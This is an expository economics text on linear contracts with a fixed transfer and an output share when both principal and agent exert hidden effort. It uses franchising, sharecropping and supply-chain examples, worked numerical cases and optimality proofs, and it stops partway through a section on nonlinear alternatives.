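# Linear contracts with a fixed transfer and a value share when both parties' efforts are hidden

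## Two hidden efforts and one shared output

In a linear contract with a fixed transfer, one party pays the other a set sum and the two split the earnings of a joint project in set proportions. Franchise agreements often take this form, with an entry fee and a royalty on sales, and so do many farm tenancies, in which the landlord takes part of the crop. The parties could in principle choose any rule for dividing the proceeds. Much of contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people motivate one another when they cannot simply enforce what they want, suggests that a more intricate rule should do better. One explanation for why so many contracts are linear anyway starts from the fact that both parties often have to work for the project to succeed.

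In an ordinary franchise, the franchisor owns the brand, advertises it and protects its reputation, while the franchisee runs one outlet under that brand. Both efforts raise the outlet's sales. Neither party can sue the other for working half-heartedly, because a court could not measure how imaginatively the franchisor advertised or how carefully the franchisee managed the outlet. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, use franchising as their leading example and explain the royalty as a response to this problem. The royalty gives the franchisor part of the revenue, so she still gains from promoting the brand, and leaves the rest to the franchisee, so he still gains from running the outlet well.

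The franchisor is the principal, who offers the contract, and the franchisee is the agent, who accepts or refuses it. (Economists usually call the principal "she" and the agent "he".) Output, y, is the money value of what the two produce, which both can see and a court can verify. In the standard setting of Laffont and Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a court enforces the signed contract.

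Moral hazard, or hidden action, arises when a party's effort affects output but the parties cannot write that effort into an enforceable contract. The effort may still be visible. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, points out, the principal may see the agent's action and still be unable to describe it in advance or prove it to a court. For example, a franchisee can notice that the franchisor has stopped advertising on television but cannot collect damages for it. Moral hazard on both sides of the same contract is called double moral hazard. Private information, or adverse selection, is a separate problem in which one party knows something relevant before signing that the other does not, such as how able a manager the franchisee is. For now, we assume that both parties know the same things when they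 sign.

The first-best is the greatest joint surplus (expected output less both parties' costs of effort) that the parties could reach if a contract could dictate their efforts. The second-best is the greatest they can reach when it cannot. The gap between them is the loss from hidden effort, and it comes from the incentive constraint, which requires each party's intended effort to be the one he or she would choose under the contract. A participation constraint also requires that each party do at least as well by signing as by walking away. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, writes the principal's problem with both constraints for a single agent. Double moral hazard adds an incentive constraint for the principal, and Cong and Zhou (2021) include it alongside the agent's in *Optimal Contract under Double Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*.

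### Selling the project

The problem is easy to solve if only the agent's effort matters. Suppose the brand needs no effort from the franchisor. Money is in thousands of dollars a year, and the franchisee's effort a is measured by the expected output it adds. Effort costs him a²/200, so its marginal cost is a/100. Its marginal benefit is 1, so the first-best effort is 100. Expected output is then 100, the cost of effort is 50 and the surplus is 50.

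The principal can achieve this without observing anything by selling the agent the outlet's entire income for a fixed price. Every extra dollar of sales is then his, so he weighs the whole benefit of his effort against its whole cost and chooses 100. If he could earn 20 elsewhere, she can charge him 30 and his participation constraint just holds.

The solution needs an agent who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average payoff, and solvent, meaning that he can pay the price however badly the year turns out. A risk-averse agent would want compensation for carrying all the risk, and an agent with limited liability, a limit on what anyone can make him pay, may not have the money. Most of the literature on hidden effort focuses on one of these two complications.

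The Academy's paper calls the outright sale a "franchise contract", a misleading name because actual franchisees typically keep paying royalties. Carroll and Bolte doubt that risk aversion or limited liability is the main consideration in many sharing arrangements between firms. If they are right, the royalty must have some other purpose.

### When the principal must work too

Now the franchisor's advertising effort, b, also adds b to expected output and costs her b²/200, so effort is equally productive and costly for both parties. At the first-best, each supplies 100, expected output is 200, total costs are 100 and the surplus is 100.

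Suppose she sells him the outlet for a fixed price as before. He works at 100 because he keeps every dollar the outlet earns. Her payment doesn't depend on the outlet's sales, so she does nothing. Expected output is 100 and the surplus is 50, half the maximum. She cannot shift this loss onto him, because he expects her to neglect the brand and will pay only what the outlet is worth without her effort. If she instead hires him at a flat wage, her effort is 100, his is zero, and the surplus is again 50.

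An equal split does better than either. Each party now gains 50 cents from an extra dollar of output and so stops at an effort of 50. Expected output is again 100, but it costs each of them 12.5, where the sale cost him 50, and the surplus is 75. The whole gain comes from the cost side, because two moderate efforts are cheaper than one strenuous one. (When the parties are not alike the best share moves away from one half, by a formula that simple models give exactly.)

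Selling the firm to the agent fails only if he owes the price whatever the principal does. In their basic model, Carroll and Bolte consider a principal who either supplies a costly input or does not, and an agent who acts afterwards. They remark that if the agent could still take his outside option after her choice, selling the firm would be as good as any other contract. She would then have to supply the input to keep him in the deal. A franchisee who has already paid his fee and fitted out a restaurant no longer has that option.

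### The team argument

An equal split leaves a quarter of the possible surplus unrealised. Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no sharing rule can draw the full effort from every member of a team if the members divide all of the output among themselves and only output is observable. A principal and an agent who both work are a team of two, so the result applies to them. The core of the argument takes four steps.

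1. At the first-best, each party works up to the point where the last unit of effort adds as much to output as it costs.
2. Left alone, each party works up to the point where the last unit of effort adds as much to his or her own payment as it costs.
3. The two points coincide only if each party's payment rises by a full dollar when output rises by a dollar.
4. The two payments always add up to output, so out of an extra dollar the parties together receive one dollar and not two.

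If the agent's payment has slope s at the first-best output, the principal's has slope 1 − s. First-best effort from both parties requires s = 1 and 1 − s = 1, which cannot both hold.

These steps cover only payment rules that are differentiable at the first-best output. For that reason, *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmström's appendix, calls this version a "fake proof". The parties could instead write a rule under which payments drop by a discrete amount as soon as output falls below the first-best level.

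The better proof also covers cliffs. Suppose output comes in one dollar short. Nobody can tell who slacked, so both the agent and the principal must lose enough pay to have deterred them from slacking. Near the first-best, slacking that lowers output by a dollar saves whoever does it about a dollar's worth of effort, so each party must lose about a dollar, or two dollars in total. But the payments add up to output, so together they fall by exactly one dollar. With n partners, the total punishment would have to be n dollars for every dollar of lost output.

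Border's proof treats output as a deterministic function of the efforts. Randomness in output makes no difference to a linear contract between risk-neutral parties, since the expected payment depends on the efforts only through expected output, but it can matter with other contracts. Cong and Zhou reach the same impossibility for random output, but they assume that the two efforts affect its distribution only through a single number, the composite effort. Other settings allow ways around the result. The Academy's paper cites schemes that balance the budget and come close to first-best effort, and Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found one that can reach it when the members dislike risk.

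Holmström's own remedy was to drop the requirement that the payments add up to output. Border describes a scheme of this kind. In the franchise example, each party could receive 60 if output reaches 200 and nothing if it falls short. Each would then willingly spend 50 on effort to earn 60. But somebody else must take the remaining 80, and the entire output whenever the target is missed. Holmström gives this new role to the principal, who stands partly outside production, and he infers that firms that separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

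A principal who also works cannot fill that role. If the franchisor kept whatever the franchisee did not receive, she could stop one unit short of the target, owe him nothing and come out about 60 ahead. An outsider is hardly safer, since he would collect 199 after a near miss but only 80 after a success, and could afford to bribe either party to slack a little. In a two-party contract, then, the payments will normally have to add up to the output.

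### The two parts of a linear contract

With the first-best out of reach, the parties have to look for the second-best. Under a linear contract the agent receives

s·y − T

and the principal receives (1 − s)·y + T. Here s is the agent's share of output and T is the fixed transfer that he pays the principal whatever the output. If T is negative, she pays him. Ghatak (2015), in *Notes on Theories of Sharecropping Tenancy and their Empirical Implications*, classifies farm tenancies in nearly this notation. A share of one with a positive T is a fixed-rent tenancy, a share of zero with a negative T is wage labour, and anything in between is sharecropping.

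The fixed transfer T is the same whether sales are good or bad, so it doesn't affect either party's choice of effort. The agent works until his share s times his marginal contribution to output equals his marginal cost, and the principal does the same with the remaining share, 1 − s. The share therefore determines both efforts and the size of the surplus, while T only divides that surplus between them.

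The parties can therefore solve their problem in two stages. They first choose the share that maximizes the joint surplus, then set T to satisfy the participation constraints. In his lecture, Holmström does the same for a single risk-averse agent. Cong and Zhou do so for two parties who both work, where the share induces the agent's intended effort and the constant leaves him just willing to sign.

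In the franchise example, an equal split gives the agent an expected 50 from sales, less 12.5 for his effort. If his best alternative is worth 20, the principal can set T at 17.5 and keep 55 after subtracting the cost of her own effort. If his alternative improves to 45, T becomes −7.5 and she keeps 30. Both parties' efforts and the surplus of 75 are the same in both cases.

Bargaining power should therefore show up in the fixed transfer and not in the share. In *Revisiting the Eswaran-Kotwal Model of Tenancy*, Ghatak and Mookherjee (2024) assume that the landowner makes all the offers, but note that this assumption is not essential if there are no limits on what the parties can pay each other. Ghatak even argues in his notes that a tenant who came to own the land would return to the old sharing contract with the former landlord, with only the side payments changed.

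All of this assumes that the agent can pay T. Ghatak considers a risk-neutral tenant who supplies all the effort but has little cash to pay rent in advance. The landlord would prefer to charge a high fixed rent but cannot collect it. If the shortfall is large enough, she takes part of the crop instead, and the tenant's effort falls. The share then has to divide the surplus as well as provide incentives, and it does both less well than before.

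### Where the idea came from

Adam Smith objected in the eighteenth century that sharecropping gives tenants too little reason to improve the land. In the 1960s and 1970s, Steven Cheung and Joseph Stiglitz attributed its survival to the need of landlord and tenant to share risk. Eswaran and Kotwal (1985) offered a different account, in which the landlord is better at management (choosing crops, buying seed, selling the harvest), the tenant is better at cultivation, and neither can observe the other's work. As Ghatak and Mookherjee stress, this account holds even if neither party minds risk. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995) built the franchising model that Carroll and Bolte regard as the seminal treatment of double moral hazard. But double moral hazard cannot fully explain sharecropping because, as Ghatak objects, share contracts also exist where the landlord takes no part in production.

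## Solving a linear contract by hand

In the franchise example, both parties' efforts were equally productive, and an even split was best. Few real partners are so evenly matched. A franchisee who runs a restaurant all week probably adds more to its sales than the franchisor's advertising does, so the franchisee should get a larger share. To work out how much larger, economists use a tractable model, meaning one they can solve by hand to get a formula for every effort, payment and surplus. In *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, a survey of research on franchising and sales forces, Lafontaine and Slade (2013) admit that linear contracts are appealing partly because they are tractable. They add that optimal contracts are rarely linear, although the contracts people sign usually are.

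### The best share

Suppose that output is

y = k_a·e_a + k_p·e_p + noise,

where e_a and e_p are the efforts of the agent and the principal, and k_a and k_p are the amounts that a unit of each adds to output. The noise stands for luck and averages zero. Because of it, neither party can work out the other's effort from the sales figures. An effort of e costs whoever makes it e²/2, so its marginal cost is e. Both parties are risk-neutral. Lafontaine and Raynaud (2002), in *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting*, solve this model for a franchisor and a franchisee. Ghatak and Mookherjee solve a version for a landlord and a tenant, in which the harvest either succeeds or fails and effort raises the chance of success.

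The agent expects to receive

s·(k_a·e_a + k_p·e_p) − T − e_a²/2.

Another unit of his effort brings him s·k_a and costs him e_a, so he stops where the two are equal. The principal does the same with her share, 1 − s. Their efforts are therefore

e_a = s·k_a and e_p = (1 − s)·k_p.

At the first-best they would supply k_a and k_p, and the surplus would be (k_a² + k_p²)/2. Under the contract the agent falls short by (1 − s)·k_a and the principal by s·k_p. With these costs, a shortfall of d lowers the surplus by d²/2, so the total loss from hidden effort is

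[(1 − s)²·k_a² + s²·k_p²]/2.

Raising s shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is smallest where a slightly higher share would save exactly as much on the agent's side as it costs on the principal's, which happens when (1 − s)·k_a² = s·k_p². Solving for s gives

s = k_a²/(k_a² + k_p²).

The productivities are squared because a more productive party responds more strongly to a given share, and each unit of its extra effort adds more to output.

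### A worked case

Let k_a = 2 and k_p = 1, so that the agent's effort is twice as productive as the principal's. The best share is 0.8. The agent then supplies effort of 1.6 and the principal 0.2.

| Arrangement | Agent's share | Agent's effort | Principal's effort | Expected output | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | – | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Best linear contract | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
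| Outright sale | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Flat wage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The even split, which was best for two equal partners, now does worse than selling the project outright. The best contract improves on the sale by only 0.1, or 5 percent, so a royalty helps only a little when one party matters much more than the other.

The last step is to set the fixed transfer. The agent expects 0.8 × 3.4 = 2.72 from his share and spends 1.28 on effort, which leaves 1.44. If his outside option is worth zero, the principal can charge him T = 1.44. She also expects 0.68 from her own share and spends 0.02 on effort, so she gets the whole surplus of 2.1.

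### What moves the share

The agent's optimal share s depends only on the ratio of the two parties' productivities. It is 0.5 if they are equally productive, 0.8 if the agent is twice as productive and 0.9 if he is three times as productive. Even at the optimal share, the parties lose a fraction s·(1 − s) of the first-best surplus, which is 16 percent in the worked case. The loss is largest, at 25 percent, when they are equally productive. Lafontaine and Raynaud report that royalties and advertising fees normally take 6 to 10 percent of a franchisee's revenue. Under the formula, this would imply that franchisees' efforts are three to four times as productive as franchisors', but that is a rough estimate because it assumes additive output and quadratic costs.

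Output is a poor guide to surplus. In the table, the outright sale yields more output than the best contract but less surplus, because the agent's last units of effort cost nearly as much as they produce while the principal does nothing. Ghatak and Mookherjee apply this point to Operation Barga, a tenancy reform that began in the Indian state of West Bengal in 1978 and gave registered tenants a legal minimum share of the crop. If a law raised s from 0.8 to 0.9 in the worked case, expected output would rise from 3.4 to 3.7 and the surplus would fall from 2.1 to 2.075. If the landlord's work mattered more than the tenant's, output would fall too. But registration was voluntary. In this model, a landlord and tenant who stayed unregistered would go back to the old share and change only T, so output would not change. Since yields rose on unregistered farms as well, Ghatak and Mookherjee conclude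 that the model cannot explain the reform's effects unless the tenant is also short of cash.

The same algebra can absorb other complications. If the agent dislikes risk, Lafontaine and Slade show that the best share becomes

s = k_a²/(k_a² + k_p² + r·σ²),

where r measures his dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. With r·σ² = 1 the agent's share in the worked case drops from 0.8 to two-thirds, because a smaller share insures him against bad luck.

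Hagiu and Wright (2016), in *Sharing revenue and control*, add a task that either party could take on, such as local advertising. If the contract fixes the amount of advertising, the agent's share doesn't change. If the agent chooses the amount, the square of advertising's productivity is added to k_a² in both the numerator and the denominator of his share. An advertising task with productivity 1 would raise his share from 0.8 to about 0.83, because the share now has to motivate two kinds of effort.

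### Bigger markets, same share

If the same franchise moves to a town where each unit of effort brings in twice as much, then k_a = 4 and k_p = 2. The best share is 16/20, which is still 0.8. The agent's effort doubles to 3.2 and the principal's to 0.4. Because each unit of effort also yields twice as much, expected output quadruples to 13.6, and the surplus quadruples to 8.4. The agent expects 10.88 from his share and his effort costs him 5.12, so the principal can now charge him a higher transfer, T = 5.76.

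The share stays put because the larger market multiplies the surplus at every possible share by four. If 0.8 beat all the other shares in the small town, it still beats them in the large one. (With a risk-averse agent this holds only if the noise grows in step with the market.)

In *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995) asked why sharing contracts are so seldom adjusted to individual partners or markets, or revised over time. They found that when both sides' efforts are hidden, the gain from customising the terms can be small or even zero. Lafontaine and Slade explain that the terms in this model need not change even as the franchise chain grows. Uniform royalties are common, though Lafontaine and Slade also mention other possible reasons, such as the cost of administering many different contracts.

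Market size does not affect the best share, which explains part of this result. Partners also differ in ability, which does change the best share in the linear-quadratic model, but ignoring the difference often loses little surplus. The loss equals the first-best surplus multiplied by the square of the error in the share. For example, a franchisee with k_a = 3 has a best share of 0.9. If the franchisor gives him the same 0.8 as everybody else, the surplus is 4.5 instead of 4.55, a loss of about 1 percent. The loss is larger for a partner with k_a = 1, whose best share is 0.5. Giving him 0.8 loses 12 percent of the surplus that the best share would produce.

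None of this explains why a chain would charge every outlet the same fixed fee. If the franchisor charged 1.44 in both towns, she would leave 4.32 with the franchisee in the larger one. The parties' efforts and the joint surplus would not change, but she would give away more than half of that surplus.

### When the efforts multiply each other

In the additive model each party can produce something alone. In many partnerships that is unrealistic, because a well-run outlet with a worthless brand sells little, and so does a famous brand with a filthy kitchen. Economists often capture this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which expected output is

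D·e_a^α·e_p^γ.

Here D is the scale of the market, and the exponents measure how strongly output responds to each effort. If the agent works 1 percent harder, output rises by about α percent. Suppose α and γ add up to no more than one and the efforts cost c_a·e_a²/2 and c_p·e_p²/2. An outright sale would now produce no output, because the principal would make no effort.

Each party again works until an extra unit of effort brings in as much as it costs. For the agent this means that his total cost of effort is always the fraction s·α/2 of expected output. The principal's is the fraction (1 − s)·γ/2. The surplus is therefore expected output multiplied by

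1 − s·α/2 − (1 − s)·γ/2,

which contains only the share and the exponents. Expected output still depends on D, c_a and c_p, but a change in any of them raises or lowers output by the same percentage at every share. They cannot affect which share is best. Maximizing the surplus gives

s/(1 − s) = √[α·(2 − γ) / (γ·(2 − α))].

With α = 2/3 and γ = 2/9, for example, the right-hand side is 2 and the agent keeps two-thirds. This share is the same in a village or a city, and whether he finds the work easy or exhausting, so there is no gain from tailoring it unless partners differ in the exponents themselves.

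This formula is a special case of one in *Percentage rent contracts between co-stores* (Moussawi-Haidar and Çömez-Dolgan, 2017), which allows effort costs to rise with other powers of effort. The paper also shows how the result can fail when two shops share a building, such as a restaurant that sublets space to a coffee chain. Each shop has its own sales, both parties' efforts raise both shops' sales, and the rent depends only on the tenant's sales. The tenant's best share then also depends on the size of the landlord's sales relative to the tenant's. In one numerical example, the tenant keeps 82 percent of its revenue, but would keep only 37 percent under the same formula if the restaurant had no sales of its own. The tenant keeps more because the restaurant benefits from the customers it attracts, and because the restaurant's own sales already give the landlord a reason to work. The share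 stays the same if both shops' sales double, but changes if only one shop grows.

Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, finds a similar uniformity when only the agent works and he has several tasks. The principal pays him a rate for each task's measured result, with no fixed transfer. Suppose the agent's cost is homogeneous of degree h, so doubling all his efforts multiplies the cost by 2 to the power h. The best rate for each task is then its value to the principal divided by h, however skilled the agent is. With quadratic costs, h is 2 and she pays half the value. If she could use a fixed transfer, she would do better to sell him the whole project, as in the one-sided case. Without one, she profits only by paying less than the tasks are worth to her.

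### What the straight line buys

Much of this simplicity comes from the contract being linear. An extra dollar of output is worth s to the agent whether the year turns out well or badly, so his incentive to work depends on a single slope. The principal's slope is 1 − s. The shape of the noise doesn't matter. The two conditions give two equations in the two efforts, and T appears in neither. In the additive model each equation contains only one effort, and in the Cobb-Douglas model taking logarithms makes both equations linear.

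Now suppose that the agent's payment could be any function of output, w(y). Moussawi-Haidar and Çömez-Dolgan set up their problem in this general form before turning to linear rents. In the notation used here, the principal would have to find the function w that maximizes her expected payoff, subject to the agent's participation constraint and an incentive constraint for each party. She would be choosing a whole function instead of a single number, and each candidate function has its own pair of effort problems to solve.

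Even a simple curve can be awkward. Suppose the principal pays the agent a bonus B if output reaches a target q, and nothing otherwise. His effort now has to satisfy

e_a = k_a·B·g(q − k_a·e_a − k_p·e_p),

where g is the density of the noise, typically a bell curve. His effort appears on both sides of the equation, along with hers. The answer depends on the exact shape of the bell, and there may be several answers. If the parties expect to miss the target by a wide margin, a little more effort hardly changes the odds and he will not bother, whereas if they expect to come close he will work hard. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. The principal's effort needs a similar equation, and she has a reason to hold back near the target, where another sale could cost her the bonus. To find the best contract she would have to repeat all this for every target and bonus, and then for every other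 shape of payment.

Some problems are hard to solve even with linear contracts. Hagiu and Wright assume that the agent learns his private benefit from the project only after he signs, partly because the calculations become intractable if he knows it beforehand.

Ghatak and Mookherjee don't need to search over curves because their harvest either succeeds or fails. Any contract therefore consists of two payments, and a share and a fixed transfer can reproduce any two payments. When output can take three or more values, requiring a linear contract rules out most of the contracts the parties could write. A linear contract can still be optimal, as in Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine's model, but this requires a separate proof.

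## Proofs that a linear contract is optimal when the environment is known

If both parties are risk-neutral, nothing limits what they can pay each other, and their efforts affect output only through a single number, then some linear contract attains the second-best, so no contract of any other shape does better. In the worked case, the best linear contract gave the agent 80 percent of output and produced a surplus of 2.1 out of a possible 2.5. A bonus, a sliding royalty or a cap on the agent's earnings could not have recovered any of the missing 0.4.

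Economists showed in the 1990s that a linear contract can be optimal when both parties know the environment, meaning the costs of effort and the odds of each level of output. Romano (1994), in *Double Moral Hazard and Resale Price Maintenance*, studied a wholesaler and a retailer who both make hidden efforts to sell a product, and Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine modeled franchising. Kim and Wang (1998), in *Linear contracts and the double moral-hazard*, examined how far the result extends. The proof below follows Cong and Zhou, who credit it to Kim and Wang and to a 2005 paper by Wang and Zhu.

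### One number for two efforts

The two efforts combine into a single number, the composite effort h. It is k_a·e_a + k_p·e_p in the additive model and e_a^α·e_p^γ in the Cobb-Douglas model. More generally, it can be any smooth function that rises with each effort at a constant or decreasing rate. Output is still partly random, but the probability of each output level depends only on h. A year of poor sales therefore suggests that h was low, but not which party slacked.

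Let M(h) be expected output and W(h) the agent's expected payment under a contract w(y) of any shape. As h rises, the agent's expected payment grows at rate W′(h) and the principal's expected share grows at rate M′(h) − W′(h). W is smooth even if w(y) jumps at some output level, because output is random and a little more effort only slightly raises the probability of reaching that level. The proof therefore covers the discontinuous payment rules for which the simple version of the team argument fails.

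### The proof

Let m_a be the agent's cost of raising h by one unit through his own effort. It equals his marginal cost of effort divided by the amount a unit of his effort adds to h. Let m_p be the same for the principal. In the additive model with quadratic costs, m_a = e_a/k_a and m_p = e_p/k_p.

1. The agent works until the gain from raising h equals his cost of raising it, so W′(h) = m_a.
2. The principal does the same with what is left, so M′(h) − W′(h) = m_p.
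3. Adding the two constraints gives M′(h) = m_a + m_p. The contract has dropped out, and one condition on the two efforts remains.
4. Among all pairs of efforts that satisfy this condition, find the pair with the largest joint surplus. No contract can produce more, because the efforts under every contract satisfy the condition.
5. At those efforts, set s = m_a/M′(h). A linear contract with this share satisfies the agent's constraint, since s·M′(h) = m_a. The principal's share of the gain is then M′(h) − m_a, which equals m_p by step 3, so her constraint holds automatically.
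6. Set T equal to the agent's expected share of output, less his cost of effort and the value of his outside option. He is then just willing to sign, and the principal keeps the rest of the surplus.

In the worked case M′(h) is 1, k_a is 2 and k_p is 1, so the condition in step 3 is e_a/2 + e_p = 1. Replacing e_p with 1 − e_a/2 turns the surplus into

0.5 + 2·e_a − 0.625·e_a²,

which is largest at e_a = 1.6. The principal's effort is then 0.2, the surplus is 2.1 and the share is 1.6/2 = 0.8. These are the numbers that the search over linear contracts gave, but nothing in this calculation assumed a linear contract.

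Step 3 also contains the team argument. The first-best would require m_a and m_p to each equal M′(h), but under any contract they only sum to M′(h).

Risk neutrality makes a dollar paid to the agent worth exactly what it costs the principal, so W′(h) cancels when the constraints are added. With no limits on payments, T can take whatever value step 6 requires. Because the two efforts combine into a composite effort, the same W′(h) appears in both constraints. If the principal's effort mainly prevented disasters while the agent's mainly produced big successes, the constraints would contain different slopes and the contract terms would not cancel.

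As Carroll and Bolte describe it, Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine's argument starts with any contract and the efforts it leads to. The ratio W′(h)/M′(h) at those efforts becomes the share in a linear contract. Both parties then face the same first-order conditions as under the original contract, so the same efforts satisfy them. A linear contract can therefore match any other contract, including the best one.

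### Writing a price into the contract

A contract can sometimes do more than divide output. For example, a wholesaler may be able to set the price at which a retailer sells, which is called resale price maintenance. In Romano's model, both firms' hidden efforts are too low even under the best attainable contract, because each firm ignores the other's gain from its effort. If the retailer also sets the price, he ignores the wholesaler's profit when choosing it. When two firms each add a markup, people usually worry that customers pay too much, and the usual remedy is a maximum price.

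Romano found that the best price restriction can be either a maximum or a minimum, because the price also interacts with the two hidden efforts. In the proof's terms, the price can change M′(h), the value of a little more composite effort. If a higher price makes each extra customer worth more to the two firms together, there is more to divide between them as a reward for effort. It may then be worth giving up some profit on price to get more effort from both. Romano argues that there are similar reasons to write other variables into the contract.

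### When first-order conditions are enough

The first two steps of the proof only ensure that neither party gains from a small change in effort, so a large change might still be worthwhile. This is easy to rule out for a linear contract if expected output rises with each party's effort at a constant or falling rate and the marginal cost of effort keeps rising. A fixed share of output minus the cost of effort then has a single peak in each party's own effort, and the first-order condition locates it. Cong and Zhou also assume that the marginal cost of effort is zero at zero effort. The best share therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1, since it is always worth inducing some effort from both parties.

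Other contracts need stronger conditions. Cong and Zhou use two that are standard in the literature on one-sided moral hazard:

- Higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property.
- Each extra unit of h raises the chance of exceeding any given level of output by less than the unit before.

Together these guarantee a single peak for a party whose pay never falls when output rises. Under a bonus contract, the agent's pay never falls, but the principal's drops by the amount of the bonus when output reaches the target, so her effort choice has to be checked directly.

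Even under these conditions, the proof shows only that the intended efforts are best replies to each other, and other pairs of efforts may be too. In the Cobb-Douglas model, neither party gains by working if the other does nothing, so a contract with the ideal share also has an equilibrium in which neither works.

### Many contracts with the same efforts

Step 5 used only the slope of the linear contract's expected payment to the agent at the intended h. Any other contract with the same slope there satisfies the same two first-order conditions. So the parties can take almost any payment formula with one adjustable rate, set the rate to give that slope, and then use the fixed transfer to divide the surplus. Carroll and Bolte attribute this observation to Kim and Wang, who say it was already known that the linear contract is one of many optimal contracts when the agent is risk-neutral.

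The worked case shows how different these contracts can look. Suppose that luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Under each contract in the table, the agent supplies effort of 1.6, the principal supplies 0.2, and the principal receives the entire surplus of 2.1.

| Contract | Variable pay | Fixed transfer T | Agent's net receipt if output is 1 | Agent's net receipt if output is 6 |
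|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% of all output | 1.44 | −0.64 | 3.36 |
| Share above a threshold | 95% of output above 1.4 | 0.78 | −0.78 | 3.59 |
| Bonus | 4.01 if output reaches 3.4 | 0.73 | −0.73 | 3.29 |

The bonus contract sets its target at 3.4, the output that the parties expect. Near that target, one more unit of expected output raises the agent's chance of earning the 4.01 bonus by about 20 percentage points. That is worth 0.80 to him, the same as under the linear contract. The principal gains the whole unit but expects to pay 0.80 more in bonuses, so she keeps 0.20. The agent earns the bonus half the time, which is worth 2.01 on average. After his effort cost of 1.28 he has 0.73 left, which the principal takes through the fixed transfer.

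Cong and Zhou give an example with a different distribution of luck, in which output always falls between 0 and 1. The agent's effort is 2.5 times as productive as the principal's, and he could earn 0.25 elsewhere. A bonus of 0.59, paid if output reaches 0.57, induces the second-best efforts, which are roughly 0.36 for the agent and 0.02 for the principal. A linear contract with a share of about 0.86 and a transfer of about 0.18 does the same. The share matches the formula for the additive model. The bonus contract has the advantage that the agent never has to pay anything, which matters if his liability is limited.

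Not every member of such a family works. If the standard deviation in the worked case were 1 instead of 2, the chance of success would respond twice as strongly to effort, so a bonus of only about 2 would give the right slope. But the agent would spend 1.28 on effort to win an average of 1, so he would need a retainer of 0.28 from the principal to sign. Once he had the retainer, he would do better to make almost no effort and give up on the bonus. He therefore wouldn't choose the intended effort, even though it satisfies the first-order condition. The linear contract, with the same 80 percent share and the same transfer of 1.44, works for either standard deviation.

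Cong and Zhou regard it as useful that many contracts are optimal. They study a hybrid contract with a threshold, a bonus for reaching it and a share of any output beyond it. Two of these three terms are enough to produce the right efforts and division of the surplus, so the firm can let a regulator or its own head office set the third.

In the composite-effort model, a linear contract is optimal but never the only optimal contract, so the theorem does not by itself explain why real contracts are linear. A franchisor and franchisee lose nothing by agreeing on a royalty, but a well-chosen bonus would serve them equally well. Kim and Wang found that adding a little risk aversion does not make the linear contract better than the alternatives. The parties may still prefer a royalty because it is simple, or because the optimal bonus depends on how much luck affects the outcome, while the optimal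 share does not. Carroll and Bolte base their own case for linear contracts on this kind of robustness.

### Shared savings in supply chains

Industrial customers buy solvents, office supplies and other "indirect" materials whose use is only loosely tied to how much the customer produces. Often either the customer or the supplier could find ways to use less. Corbett and DeCroix (2001), in *Shared-Savings Contracts for Indirect Materials in Supply Chains*, studied contracts meant to give both a reason to try. The customer typically pays a fixed service fee plus an amount that depends on how much material it uses. Corbett, DeCroix and Ha (2005), in *Optimal shared-savings contracts in supply chains*, treated these contracts as a case of double moral hazard.

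This is a linear contract in which output is the value of the material saved. Suppose a drum of solvent costs the supplier 100 to provide. Under an ordinary contract the customer might pay 150 a drum, so each drum saved is worth 150 to the customer and costs the supplier 50 in lost profit. The customer's share of the saving is then 1.5 and the supplier's is −0.5, so the supplier has no incentive to save solvent. If the price is 60 instead, and a fixed fee covers the difference, each drum saved is worth 60 to the customer and 40 to the supplier, so the customer's share s is 0.6.

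The proof above assumes that the marginal cost of effort keeps rising. In practice, a firm that wants to save solvent may pay technicians by the day, and the tenth day costs as much as the first. Corbett, DeCroix and Ha extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions that includes constant marginal costs. They found that the supplier can still always achieve the second-best with a linear shared-savings contract. But the best terms now depend on the circumstances in a more complicated way, and a small change in the circumstances can make profit a badly behaved function of the contract terms. They conclude that linear contracts are enough in many such relationships, provided the parties choose the terms carefully.

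With constant marginal costs, the surplus can have two peaks, one where the customer keeps the whole saving and one where the supplier does. Suppose that H days of work save 2·√H, that a day costs the customer 1 and the supplier 0.9, and that it makes no difference whose technicians do the work. The party with more to gain per unit of cost then does all the work. The surplus is 1 if the customer keeps the whole saving and 1.11 if the supplier does. It shrinks as the share moves inward from either end, and is only 0.84 when the customer's share is 0.6. With rising marginal costs, the surplus had one peak, somewhere in the middle.

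A supplier who started at 0.6 and kept making small improvements would therefore raise the customer's share to 1 and stop there, a tenth short of the best contract, which gives the customer a share of 0. If the supplier's daily cost rose from 0.9 to 1.1, the best share for the customer would jump from 0 to 1.

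## Cases where a nonlinear contract does better

No contract beats the best linear one when both parties are risk-neutral, nothing limits what they can pay each other, and their efforts affect the value only through a single number. If any of these conditions fails, a curved payment schedule, a cap or a bonus can do strictly better. The parties can also improve on a linear contract if one of them can see the other's effort, even though a court cannot. A linear contract that loses 1 percent of the surplus may still be worth using because it is simple.

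### When output shows who did what

When output depends only on a composite of the two parties' efforts, low output doesn't reveal who shirked. Carroll and Bolte construct an example in which it can. The principal first decides whether to supply an input, without which output is zero. If she supplies it, the agent chooses an effort e between 1 and 2. Half the time, output is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 regardless of e. The other half, it falls between 1 and 2, with an average of e.

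Suppose the agent's effort costs him (e − 1)²/2 and his outside option is worth zero. His effort affects output only half the time, so another unit adds 0.5 to expected output, and first-best effort is 1.5. At that effort, expected output is 1 and his cost is 0.125.

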